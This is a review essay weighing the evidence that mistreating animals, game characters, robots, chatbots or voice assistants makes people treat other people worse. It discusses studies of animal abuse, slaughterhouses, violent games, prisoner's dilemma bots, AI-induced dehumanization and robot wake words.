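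Gullone argues that we should expect cruelty to animals and violence to people to go together, since antisocial behaviours generally do. They also seem to share some origins. In Kellert and Felthous's interviews, 75 per cent of aggressive criminals reported repeated and excessive abuse as children, compared with 31 per cent of non-aggressive criminals and 10 per cent of non-criminals. A child who learns at home that the strong may hurt the weak could hurt both the dog and his classmates, without his cruelty to the dog causing his violence to people.

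Cruelty to an animal is sometimes also an attack on a person. In an Australian comparison that Gullone describes, 46 per cent of women recruited through domestic violence services said their partner had threatened to hurt or kill a pet, compared with 6 per cent of other women. Many such men hurt the animal to frighten or control the woman. Because their cruelty was directed at her from the start, these are not cases of cruelty spreading from animals to people.

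An invented example shows how much a common disposition can explain by itself. Imagine a town of 100,000 adults, of whom 10,000 are callous and 90,000 are not. Suppose that:

- among the callous, 20 per cent abuse animals and 50 per cent are violent to people;
- among everyone else, 1 per cent abuse animals and 3 per cent are violent to people;
- within each group, abusing animals makes no difference to whether a person is violent.

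The last assumption means that cruelty to animals has no effect on whether anyone becomes violent. The town has 2,000 callous animal abusers, of whom 1,000 are violent, and 900 other animal abusers, of whom 27 are violent. In total, 1,027 of the 2,900 animal abusers are violent, or 35 per cent. Of the 97,100 people who do not abuse animals, 4,000 callous people and 2,673 others are violent, or 7 per cent. Animal abusers are therefore five times as likely to be violent, almost the same ratio as in Massachusetts, although nobody in this town became violent by hurting an animal.

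Now suppose the town bans animal abuse and everyone obeys. The number of violent people stays at 7,700. If the councillors had assumed that cruelty caused the whole difference in violence between the 2,900 abusers and their neighbours, they would have expected about 830 fewer. The ban is still worth having because it spares the animals, but it doesn't make people safer. It also removes a useful warning sign, since more than one in three animal abusers was violent. In a real town, some people would break the ban, and their arrests would restore some of that warning.

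The example doesn't show that cruelty has no effect in real towns. A callous disposition and cruelty itself could both contribute to violence, in which case a ban would prevent some violence, but less than the raw comparison suggests. To estimate how much it would prevent, researchers would have to compare callous people who abuse animals with equally callous people who don't. That is difficult because behavior such as animal abuse is one of the main signs that a person is callous.

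A ban on abusing robots would not have the first of these consequences. If everyone in the town obeyed it, there would be as many violent people as before, and the ban would not have protected any animals.

### Slaughterhouses

Gullone excludes farming and veterinary work from her definition of animal abuse because the people who do it do not aim to cause suffering. So the research on abusers does not bear on Kant's butchers, or on the farm-hands and technicians who Carruthers thought were in no danger of becoming callous. Beirne (2004), in *From Animal Abuse to Interhuman Violence*, found that the evidence for a progression from abusing animals to violence against people was disjointed and its methods often unclear, and suggested that researchers also study places where harming animals is routine and socially acceptable.

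If slaughterhouse work is linked to crime, a common disposition is less likely to explain the link, because most people take the job for the money and not because they like hurting animals. Fitzgerald, Kalof and Dietz (2009), in *Slaughterhouses and Increased Crime Rates*, tested whether the work affects crime nearby, using data on slaughterhouse employment, arrests and reported crimes in 581 rural American counties from 1994 to 2002. They compared each county with itself in other years, which removes the influence of anything about a county that stays the same, and controlled for poverty, unemployment, migration and the number of young men.

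Slaughterhouses might attract crime simply because they offer newcomers dangerous, repetitive and badly paid work. To check this, the researchers included five other industries with some of the same features, such as steel forging, truck trailer manufacturing and industrial laundries. An average slaughterhouse, with 175 workers, raised the expected figure from about 69 to 72 on a combined scale of arrests for nine kinds of crime, and from 115 to 120 on a similar scale of reported crimes. None of the five other industries had a significant effect on either scale.

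These results seem to support Kant, but Fitzgerald and colleagues' findings on particular crimes are much less clear. For 1994 to 1997, higher slaughterhouse employment was associated with more arrests in total and more arrests for violent crime. For the whole period, it was associated with more arrests for rape and other sex offences, but with fewer arrests in total, fewer arrests for violent crime and fewer reports of rape. For a plant with 175 workers, the whole-period estimates imply about 6 per cent more arrests for rape and about 11 per cent fewer reports of it, and it is hard to see how slaughterhouse work could cause both.

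The researchers blame a change in the official statistics. From 1998, the figures for slaughterhouses also included very small businesses that butcher animals for their owners, and these may have diluted the effect of the big plants. But dilution should bring an effect closer to zero, and several became significantly negative. The researchers also suggest that small businesses might strengthen a community and so reduce crime, but they did not test this.

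Slaughterhouse employment had no significant effect on arrests for murder in either period. This does not fully answer Nozick's question about butchers and murder, because rural counties have few murders and county-wide figures cannot show who committed a crime. The extra arrests may have been of slaughterhouse workers, their neighbours or people passing through. The study gives some reason to suspect that industrial killing harms the places where it happens, but it cannot show that such killing makes the workers cruel.

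### Violent video games

Playing violent video games is legal and extremely common, so players are not a small, unusual group, as people who torture animals are. Researchers can also ask volunteers to play, which would be unethical with animal cruelty.

Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018), in *Metaanalysis of the relationship between violent video game play and physical aggression over time*, pooled 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 young people for between three months and four years. They tested whether those who played violent games more became more physically aggressive later, controlling for their initial aggression. This control helps with the problem of a common disposition, because a boy who was already aggressive does not count as evidence against the games. The standardised effect was 0.11, or 0.08 after also controlling for every other factor the studies had measured. An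 effect of 0.08 means that a teenager whose violent play is one standard deviation above average later scores, on average, 0.08 standard deviations higher for aggression than otherwise predicted.

Two years later, in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth aggressive behaviour?* (2020), Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson pooled 28 samples with about 21,000 young people. They found a rather similar overall correlation, 0.059, but reached the opposite conclusion. A correlation of that size accounts for about a third of one per cent of the differences in aggression between young people. In the studies that followed more of the recognised good practices, the correlation was 0.012, which could not be distinguished from zero. The correlation was also smaller in longer studies, although it ought to grow over the years if each evening of play hardened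 the player a little.

The two teams disagree less about the size of the effect than about whether such a small effect is real. In *Finding common ground in meta-analysis "wars" on violent video games*, Mathur and VanderWeele (2019) tried to reconcile earlier meta-analyses by looking at how the effects varied across studies as well as at the averages. On their reading, all the meta-analyses show that violent games increase aggression in the vast majority of settings, but almost always by very little. This description is helpful, but it does not settle whether the games cause the increase, because a bias shared by most of the studies would also produce small positive effects nearly everywhere.

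Researchers can reduce such bias by committing to an analysis before they know the results. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019) did this in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*. They asked 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15 about the games they had been playing, and used official ratings to decide how violent the games were. They also asked parents or other carers about the teenagers' aggressive behaviour. The teenagers who played violent games were no more aggressive than the rest. Carers do not see everything, however, and a survey at one point in time could not have proved that games cause aggression even if it had found a link.

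*Does playing violent video games cause aggression?* (2019), by Simone Kühn and colleagues, comes closest to the experiment that the brutalization argument needs. For two months, adults played *Grand Theft Auto V*, a game full of shooting and robbery, *The Sims 3*, a game about running a household, or no game at all. The researchers found no significant changes in aggression or empathy, either immediately afterwards or two months later. But with only 77 participants, they could have missed anything but a fairly large effect. They would have needed roughly 1,200 to detect an effect as small as the one Prescott and her colleagues report.

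The research on games rules out a large effect fairly convincingly, but a very small one remains possible. The studies mostly concern minor aggression among young people, such as pushing and hitting, not serious violence.

### From animals and games to robots

The research on animals gives some reason to expect that a man who torments a lifelike robot for pleasure is more likely than average to be violent. How much more likely depends on how unusual his behavior is. Hardly anyone tortures a dog, and a person who does has ignored its pain, the law and the disgust of nearly everyone he knows. A person who hits a robot has ignored much less. Everyone in Bartneck and Hu's experiment hit one, and an act that everyone performs can't be used to identify dangerous people.

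The kind of cruelty probably matters too. Felthous and Kellert, whom Gullone quotes, concluded that repeated, serious cruelty to animals that people value, such as dogs, is more closely connected with violence than isolated acts or cruelty to rats. Brutalization could explain this if dogs arouse more sympathy, so that a person who hurts one has more to suppress. But a disposition behind both the cruelty and the violence could explain it equally well, because only a very callous person would keep hurting a dog. On either explanation, a man who repeatedly makes a robot dog whimper should worry us more than one who kicks a robot vacuum cleaner. Taking the robot away could make him less dangerous only on the first explanation, and the research on animals gives little reason to think it would.

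Studies of violent video games are a better guide than studies of animal cruelty to whether the appearance of suffering can harden someone who knows that nothing suffers. They suggest that any such effect is likely to be small, though a robot's body might make it larger. The studies also measure violent play as a whole, which is mostly combat. A player who slowly hurts a harmless character because he enjoys hearing it beg is much closer to the man with the whimpering robot, but the studies average his results with those of players who only wanted to win.

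Levy's worry that children copy what they see has rather more support. Thompson and Gullone surveyed 281 adolescents, and those who had seen a friend, parent or other relative abuse an animal reported more animal abuse of their own. Those who had seen a stranger do it reported less. If robots are similar, a father who beats one at home is a worse influence than the unfamiliar older children on Darling's playground, and restraining those children would require a general law. But the survey cannot show that watching abuse causes more of it. A son who hits things as his father does may have inherited his father's temper, or learned it from the way his father treats people.

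## Evidence from robots, voice assistants and chatbots

Researchers cannot randomly assign children to violent fathers or adults to torture dogs, so studies of animal cruelty have to compare people who already differ. But an experimenter can, without hurting anyone, randomly choose which volunteers insult a chatbot or kick a robot and then watch how they treat other people. Testing the brutalization argument requires such an experiment, and the studies so far fall short of it in different ways.

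### A fair test

Suppose researchers randomly assign adults to three groups. For a month, people in the first group spend ten minutes a day hurting a lifelike robot that cringes and whimpers. The second group does routine tasks with the same robot, and the third looks after it. Some weeks after the last session, each person meets a stranger who needs a small favour, such as help picking up dropped papers. Observers who do not know which group the person was in record whether the person helps.

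Random assignment would spread callous people evenly across the groups, so callousness that people already had could not explain a difference between them. Researchers would need the neutral group to tell whether cruelty had made people worse or care had made them better. The delay matters because ten minutes of shouting may leave a person briefly irritable, which is not the hardening that Kant described. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups, the researchers would need about 400 people in each.

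Even this experiment might not show what enjoying cruelty does to people. Volunteers who hurt a robot because an experimenter told them to are more like Milgram's participants than like the man who makes his robot dog whimper because he enjoys the sound. If hurting the robot did not change them, a defender of the argument could say that only people who enjoy cruelty become hardened by it. Letting volunteers choose how to treat the robot would not solve this, because the callous ones would choose cruelty and the groups would differ from the start.

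Researchers could get around this by giving half the volunteers a robot that whimpers and the other half a plain one, letting them do as they like, and later comparing everyone in the first group with everyone in the second. This would show whether putting whimpering robots in homes makes people treat each other worse, but not what cruelty does to a particular person. The effect on people in general is closer to what a legislator wants to know.

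### Blaming a chatbot

In *How Human Is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) did randomly assign some people to be unpleasant to a machine. They recruited 200 Americans whose jobs included supervising others and gave them two tasks to do with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. The first was to write a company's public statement after complaints that one of its toys had harmed people's health. The second was to ask ChatGPT whether the company should warn its customers even if doing so might ruin the business and eliminate 200 jobs. After ChatGPT's first answer to each task, participants asked it twice to do better. One group asked angrily, another blamed ChatGPT and told it to feel ashamed, a third praised it and told it to feel proud, and the last kept a neutral tone.

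Everyone then wrote a short email to Jamie, an imaginary subordinate who had admitted forgetting a critical test on a new product. The researchers asked participants to write what they would really send, without using AI. To detect anyone who pasted the text into a chatbot, they hid an instruction in white type to use the word "oblivious", and 19 people were caught this way. Two raters who did not know which group each participant was in scored the remaining emails from 1 to 5. Emails from people who had blamed ChatGPT averaged 2.21 for negative emotion, compared with 1.38 for emails from people who had praised it. The difference is roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is a large effect for a few minutes of typing.

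Bernays and colleagues report a significant difference in hostility toward others only between people who blamed ChatGPT and people who praised it. They conclude that people become more hostile after blaming it, but the same result could mean that people become gentler after praising it. Comparison with the neutral group should settle which explanation is right, but it does not support their conclusion. They also report no significant effect of anger on the emails, although shouting at a chatbot seems at least as close to cruelty as telling it to be ashamed.

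Some of the reported statistics are inconsistent. On hostility, the blame group averaged 2.08 and the praise group 1.21. The researchers report a t value of 3.68 with 147 degrees of freedom and a p value of 0.013, but that t value corresponds to a p value of about 0.0003, or about 0.002 after a strict correction for comparing four groups in pairs. The figures for disappointment have the same problem, but those for negative emotion are consistent with a standard correction. The discrepancies may be misprints or the result of a further correction that the researchers do not explain. The difference in hostility would be statistically significant at the usual threshold with any of these p values, but the correct p value is uncertain.

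The researchers included only 131 people in their analysis of ChatGPT's answers, mainly because many of the others had not asked it for the right kind of statement. Yet they analysed 151 emails, so at least 20 must have come from people they had excluded from the ChatGPT analysis.

Even if the result is sound, it may have little to do with hardening. The blame group had just spent several minutes telling ChatGPT that its work was shameful, and they may simply have carried on in the same style when they answered a person whose work had gone wrong. Mood could also explain the result. Raters judged that ChatGPT improved its answers more when people praised it than when they stayed neutral, but not significantly more when people blamed it, so those who gave praise may have finished the task more satisfied. And because Jamie did not exist, the emails show how people said they would treat a subordinate,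 rather than how they treat a real one.

### Playing against a bot

In two much larger experiments, people's choices affected how much money a real stranger could earn. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) had 4,171 American adults play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A player earns the most by defecting while the other cooperates, and the least by cooperating while the other defects. Both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

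Participants played ten rounds with a first partner. The researchers told some that this partner was a bot and the others that it was another participant, but it was always a simple program. It followed one of four strategies: always cooperating, always defecting, choosing at random, or playing tit for tat (cooperating in the first round and then copying the participant's last move). Everyone then played ten more rounds with a new partner, whom the researchers correctly described as human.

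In the first experiment, people who thought they had played against a bot cooperated less with the human they met next. Their odds of cooperating were about half as high (odds ratio 0.48), so someone who would otherwise cooperate in 60 per cent of rounds would cooperate in about 42 per cent. In the second experiment the odds ratio was 0.74, which would lower that person's rate to about 53 per cent.

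The second figure is the better estimate. In the first experiment, people who had played against a bot were more likely to doubt that their new partner was a real person, and this suspicion may have made them cooperate less. Harrell and Traeger had also paired people from the same condition, so two players with the same discouraging experience could make each other less cooperative. In the second experiment, they paired people without regard to condition. The overall difference in suspicion disappeared, and a smaller effect on cooperation remained.

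The first partner's strategy also affected how often people cooperated with the next human. Compared with a partner who chose at random, one who played tit for tat roughly tripled the odds of cooperation in the first experiment and nearly doubled them in the second. A partner who always cooperated had a smaller effect in the same direction. In the second experiment, these benefits had faded by about halfway through the new game. People whose first partner had always defected began the new game cooperating about as often as those whose first partner had chosen at random, but within a few rounds they were cooperating less.

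These effects were about as strong when the first partner was supposedly a bot as when it was supposedly a person. So a selfish machine may make people less generous to each other, even if they have done nothing to it. Harrell and Traeger cite a related experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which people who had dealt with an unfair algorithm were later less willing to punish an unfair human. Both findings concern how people are affected by the way a machine treats them, whereas Kant and Darling worry about how people are affected by the way they treat animals or robots.

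Harrell and Traeger suspected that people cooperated less after playing a bot because they had felt less empathy for it. Before the game in the second experiment, they asked participants about their compassion for the first partner and their efforts to see things from its point of view. People expecting a bot scored 0.91 points lower on empathy. Each extra point of empathy for the first partner went with about 12 per cent higher odds of cooperating with the second. When the researchers controlled for empathy, the odds ratio for having played a bot rose from 0.74 to 0.82, which suggests that lower empathy explains part of the effect.

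This part of the evidence is weaker than the rest because empathy was not randomly assigned. A warm person may report more compassion for any partner and also cooperate more with everyone. Harrell and Traeger acknowledge that they did not measure how empathetic participants were to begin with. They also suggest another explanation, that switching from a predictable bot to an unpredictable human might itself make people cautious.

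Participants in these experiments cooperated less with supposed bots, took more advantage of bots that always cooperated as the rounds went on, and then treated humans worse. This is not good evidence for the brutalization argument, because the participants' own bad conduct toward the bot cannot be the main explanation for the later difference. The researchers assigned the partner's label and strategy, but not how participants treated it. Their main analysis also controlled for how much each person had cooperated in the first ten rounds, so the odds ratio of 0.74 compares people who had treated their first partners about equally well.

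Defecting against a bot is also a poor proxy for cruelty. It deprives a program of money it cannot spend. Participants in these experiments saw only a picture of a robot, and the bot made choices but showed no distress. On Flattery's account, people become hardened by repeatedly overriding their sympathy, but participants who expected a bot felt less sympathy before they had done anything, so they had less to override.

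If the same thing happens outside the laboratory, the danger comes from spending time with partners who need no consideration, and polite users would face it as well as rude ones. A rule against mistreating bots would then do little good. Letting people deal with a human where that matters, or programming bots to reciprocate, might help more. These conclusions rest on sessions that averaged about ten minutes in the first experiment and thirteen in the second, with the human partner following straight after the bot.

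### When machines seem to have feelings

If people treat each other worse because they feel too little for bots, making machines more humanlike might help. Harrell and Traeger suggest that robots with a human appearance or humanlike emotions might bring cooperation closer to the level people show one another. But such machines might also worsen how people regard each other. In five studies reported in *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) found that people who learned about machines with apparent social and emotional abilities tended to think less of human beings, or to care less about how employers treat people.

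Kim and McGill explain this by assimilation, in which people's view of a category shifts toward an example they have in mind. Someone who has just thought about a politician involved in a scandal, for instance, tends to trust politicians in general less. They argue that people start to count a machine that seems to have feelings as something like a person. But people still credit it with much less of a mind than a human being, so including it in the category lowers their view of what people are like.

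Their fourth study shows the pattern most directly. They gave 280 people an article about AI that ended either by praising its ability to understand and respond to emotions or by stressing the limits of that ability. Participants then rated AI and an ordinary person on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a mature human being). Those who read the praise put AI at 41 and the person at 78, while the other group put AI at 27 and the person at 83.

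After reading about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses, participants next chose whether they would want a gift card from Amazon or Costco if they won a draw. In the group that had read about emotionally gifted AI, 65 per cent chose Amazon, compared with 52 per cent of the others. In the fifth study, 331 people read about a virtual customer service assistant and could donate a 25-cent bonus to a mental health fund for the human staff. Of those told that the assistant adapted to customers' emotions, 37 per cent donated the bonus, compared with 50 per cent of those told that it only prepared summaries.

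These choices were real, though small, whereas the first study measured only intentions. Participants watched a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing or running an obstacle course. They then rated how much they would support replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsules, or tracking their every movement with wristbands. Average support was 3.04 out of 7 after the dancing video and 2.64 after the obstacle course video.

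Two of the other studies help explain when the effect occurs. A therapy program that responded to feelings significantly lowered people's view of humanity, but a program that diagnosed illnesses did not. When Kim and McGill told people that the dancing robot could also see infrared and X-rays, the effect reversed, and people rated human beings as *more* human than they did after watching the obstacle course. The researchers think these abilities made the boundary between people and machines obvious again.

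Several of the differences in these studies are only just statistically significant, although the researchers preregistered all five studies. The gift card is an indirect measure of indifference to workers, since an enthusiastic article about AI might also make readers favour a technology company. In the fifth study, only the description of the less emotional assistant mentioned passing customers on to a human operator, which may have reminded readers of the staff they could help. But everyone rated a human operator before deciding about the money, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

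None of the participants mistreated a machine, so these results don't show whether mistreating machines leads people to mistreat each other. But they complicate Darling's hope that protecting social robots would reinforce decency toward people. A campaign against kicking robots might succeed by making people feel that robots have feelings. If Kim and McGill are right, it might also slightly lower people's regard for waiters and warehouse staff. Kant thought it a mistake to confuse a duty with regard to a dog with a duty to the dog. People who made the same mistake about robots might treat other people a little worse as a result.

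A campaign could try to avoid this by condemning cruelty while also saying that robots feel nothing, but on Flattery's account such reminders may not work. Kim and McGill's results therefore give a second reason, besides the danger of cruel habits, for Flattery's view that designers should make robots seem less able to feel.

### Manners and voice assistants

Many parents worry that children who bark orders at voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri, which never take offence, might learn to speak to people the same way. In *Thank You, Siri* (2019), Burton and Gaskin surveyed and observed 274 people to compare their general politeness with their politeness toward digital assistants. They had expected the way people treat assistants to affect how they treat each other. According to Neuroscience News' *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?*, they found little reason to worry about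 adults.

This is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers did not assign anyone to be rude, and Siri shows no pain when somebody snaps at it. Burton and Gaskin mostly studied young adults, whose manners had already formed. They expected a stronger effect in children and with robots whose eyes and movements make them easier to treat as persons.

To encourage good manners, Amazon first developed a mode in which Alexa required children to say "please", and later chose to praise them for saying it. Williams, Grollman and colleagues, in *Excuse Me, Robot*, thought that changing the wake word, the phrase that makes a device start listening, would work better. "Excuse me, Pepper" leads naturally to an indirect request such as "could you bring me a coffee?", whereas "Hey Pepper" is easier to follow with an order. They had 30 students each give four food orders to the humanoid robot Pepper. Students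 who had to say "Excuse me" made an average of 3.7 indirect requests, compared with 2.3 for those who said "Hey".

The evidence for a difference was weak, because the results were only about two and a half times as likely if the wake word mattered as if it did not. Williams and colleagues also measured politeness only toward the robot and left its effect on people for later research. Wen, Barton and colleagues (2022) ran a text-based experiment with 90 people and found that wake words containing "please" discouraged politeness, apparently because "Pepper, please" leads straight into a command. The habits carried over to people, since participants whose wake word was "Hey" or "Excuse me" also made more indirect requests of their human teammates.

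In *Fresh Start*, Wen, Hanson and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment face to face. Their study is the best test of whether manners toward a machine spread to people. They randomly assigned 69 people to say "Hey Pepper", "Excuse me Pepper" or "Pepper please" whenever they gave the robot a food order. After each order, participants told one of two human teammates, both working for the researchers, where to deliver the food. The "please" group phrased 27 per cent of their requests to the robot indirectly, compared with 68 per cent in the "Hey" group and 74 per cent in the "Excuse me" group.

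All three groups were polite to their human teammates, making between 74 and 86 per cent of their requests indirectly. The results were nearly five times as likely if the wake word had no effect on indirectness as if it had one. But the word "please" did carry over. The people who had to say it to the robot spent several minutes giving the robot blunt orders, yet they used "please" in 46 per cent of their requests to humans, compared with 14 per cent for people who said "Hey".

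The contrast with the text-based study may matter for chatbots. Wen and colleagues suggest that people typing to strangers may not have believed their human teammates were real, or may have treated everyone on the screen as part of the same program. They also suggest that people are more considerate of each other's feelings in person. Bernays and colleagues' supervisors typed their emails to someone they never met, and Harrell and Traeger's players knew their partners only as a series of choices on a screen. Habits formed with machines may therefore spread more easily to people known only through text on a screen. If so, someone who abuses a chatbot is more likely to be curt in a work email than in person. However, the face-to-face experiment was small, and its interactions usually lasted only five to seven minutes, which may have been too short for bluntness to become a habit.

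None of these wake-word studies tested children. In a study published in 2021, Alexis Hiniker's group at the University of Washington tested 22 children aged five to ten. An animated robot or cactus on a tablet taught each child to say "bungo" whenever the character began to speak slowly. All of the children learned to do this, and 77 per cent later did it with a second character. Then the child's parent began to speak slowly, and afterwards a researcher did the same. Of the 19 children whose parents did this, 68 per cent said "bungo" to the parent, but only 18 per cent of all 22 children said it to the researcher.

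Children who used the word with their parents mostly treated it as a game, though some interrupted their parents and others asked crossly why their parents were acting like robots. With the researcher, several waited patiently and exchanged knowing looks with their parents. Hiniker concluded that children have a deep sense that robots are not people. This counts against Darling's suggestion that a small child could easily equate kicking a robot with kicking a cat. However, the characters in this study were drawings on a tablet, and most of the children were older than the toddlers Darling had in mind.

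The results are less reassuring about how children treat their parents than about how they treat strangers. Children seem to relax their manners with the people they trust most, so a rude habit picked up from a machine might appear first at home. The researcher's turn also always came after the parent's, when the children may have tired of the joke. And "bungo" was a harmless routine that a machine had invited the children to use. A child who repeats this new game with her mother gives us little evidence of what she would learn from making a robot cry.

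### Watching someone else do it

In Levy's version of the argument, the danger is that children will copy adults they see mistreating robots. Taeshik Gong of Hanyang University in South Korea studied adult onlookers in research published in 2025, using videos of customers and service robots. According to Times Higher Education's *Revealing Psychological Pathways Shaping Behavior of Customer Witnessing Robot Mistreatment* (2026), a sponsored summary of the research, he found that watching another customer mistreat a robot led some people to regard incivility as normal, while others felt empathy and became more inclined to act considerately. Which response prevailed depended partly on how humanlike the robot was and on how important being moral was to the viewer's identity.

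The first response gives Levy some support, but it concerns how people treat robots. Gong says only that customers who get used to mistreating robots may go on to mistreat human staff. It is also unclear from the summary whether he measured what viewers did or only what they said they would do. People watching a video can't be rude to the robot in it, so it is safer to treat his findings only as evidence about attitudes and intentions.

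Gong recommends giving service robots expressive eyes and emotional voices so that bystanders will sympathise with them. Kim and McGill's results suggest that this could harm the people who work beside the robots. A study in a hotel or shop could test both effects by varying how emotional the robot seems and recording how customers treat the robot and the human staff.

Of the studies described here, only the one by Bernays and colleagues assigned people to be deliberately unpleasant to a machine. The longest follow-up was 24 hours, in the study by Hiniker's group, which asked parents to keep speaking slowly at home during that time. Of the 20 parents who tried it, 11 reported that their children still said "bungo".

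| Study | Design | Outcome toward people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernays and colleagues | Random assignment to anger, blame, praise or a neutral tone toward ChatGPT | Email to an imaginary subordinate in the same session | More negative after blame than after praise; no significant contrast with the neutral group reported |
| Harrell and Traeger | Random assignment to a first partner labelled bot or human, with one of four strategies | Cooperation with a real person immediately afterwards | Less cooperation after a "bot" (odds ratios 0.48 and 0.74); the first partner's strategy also carried over |
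| Kim and McGill, Study 1 | Random assignment to a video of a robot dancing or running an obstacle course | Intentions only: support for harsh working conditions | More support after the dancing |
| Kim and McGill, Studies 4 and 5 | Random assignment to descriptions of AI as more or less emotionally able | Real choices: a gift card and a small donation | Less concern for workers when AI seemed more emotionally able |
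| Burton and Gaskin | Survey and observation of 274 people, with no assignment to be rude | General politeness | No sign that assistants make adults ruder |
| Williams and colleagues | Random assignment of 30 students to a polite or ordinary wake word | None; politeness toward the robot only | Weak evidence that "Excuse me" makes requests to the robot more polite |
| Wen and colleagues (2023) | Random assignment of 69 people to one of three wake words | Spoken requests to human teammates in the same session | Bluntness did not carry over; the word "please" did |
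| University of Washington | 22 children learned a routine from an animated character | Use of the routine with a parent and a researcher | 68 per cent used it with a parent, 18 per cent with the researcher |
| Times Higher Education on Gong | Videos of customers mistreating service robots | No direct test of conduct toward human staff | Some viewers came to see incivility as normal, others felt empathy |
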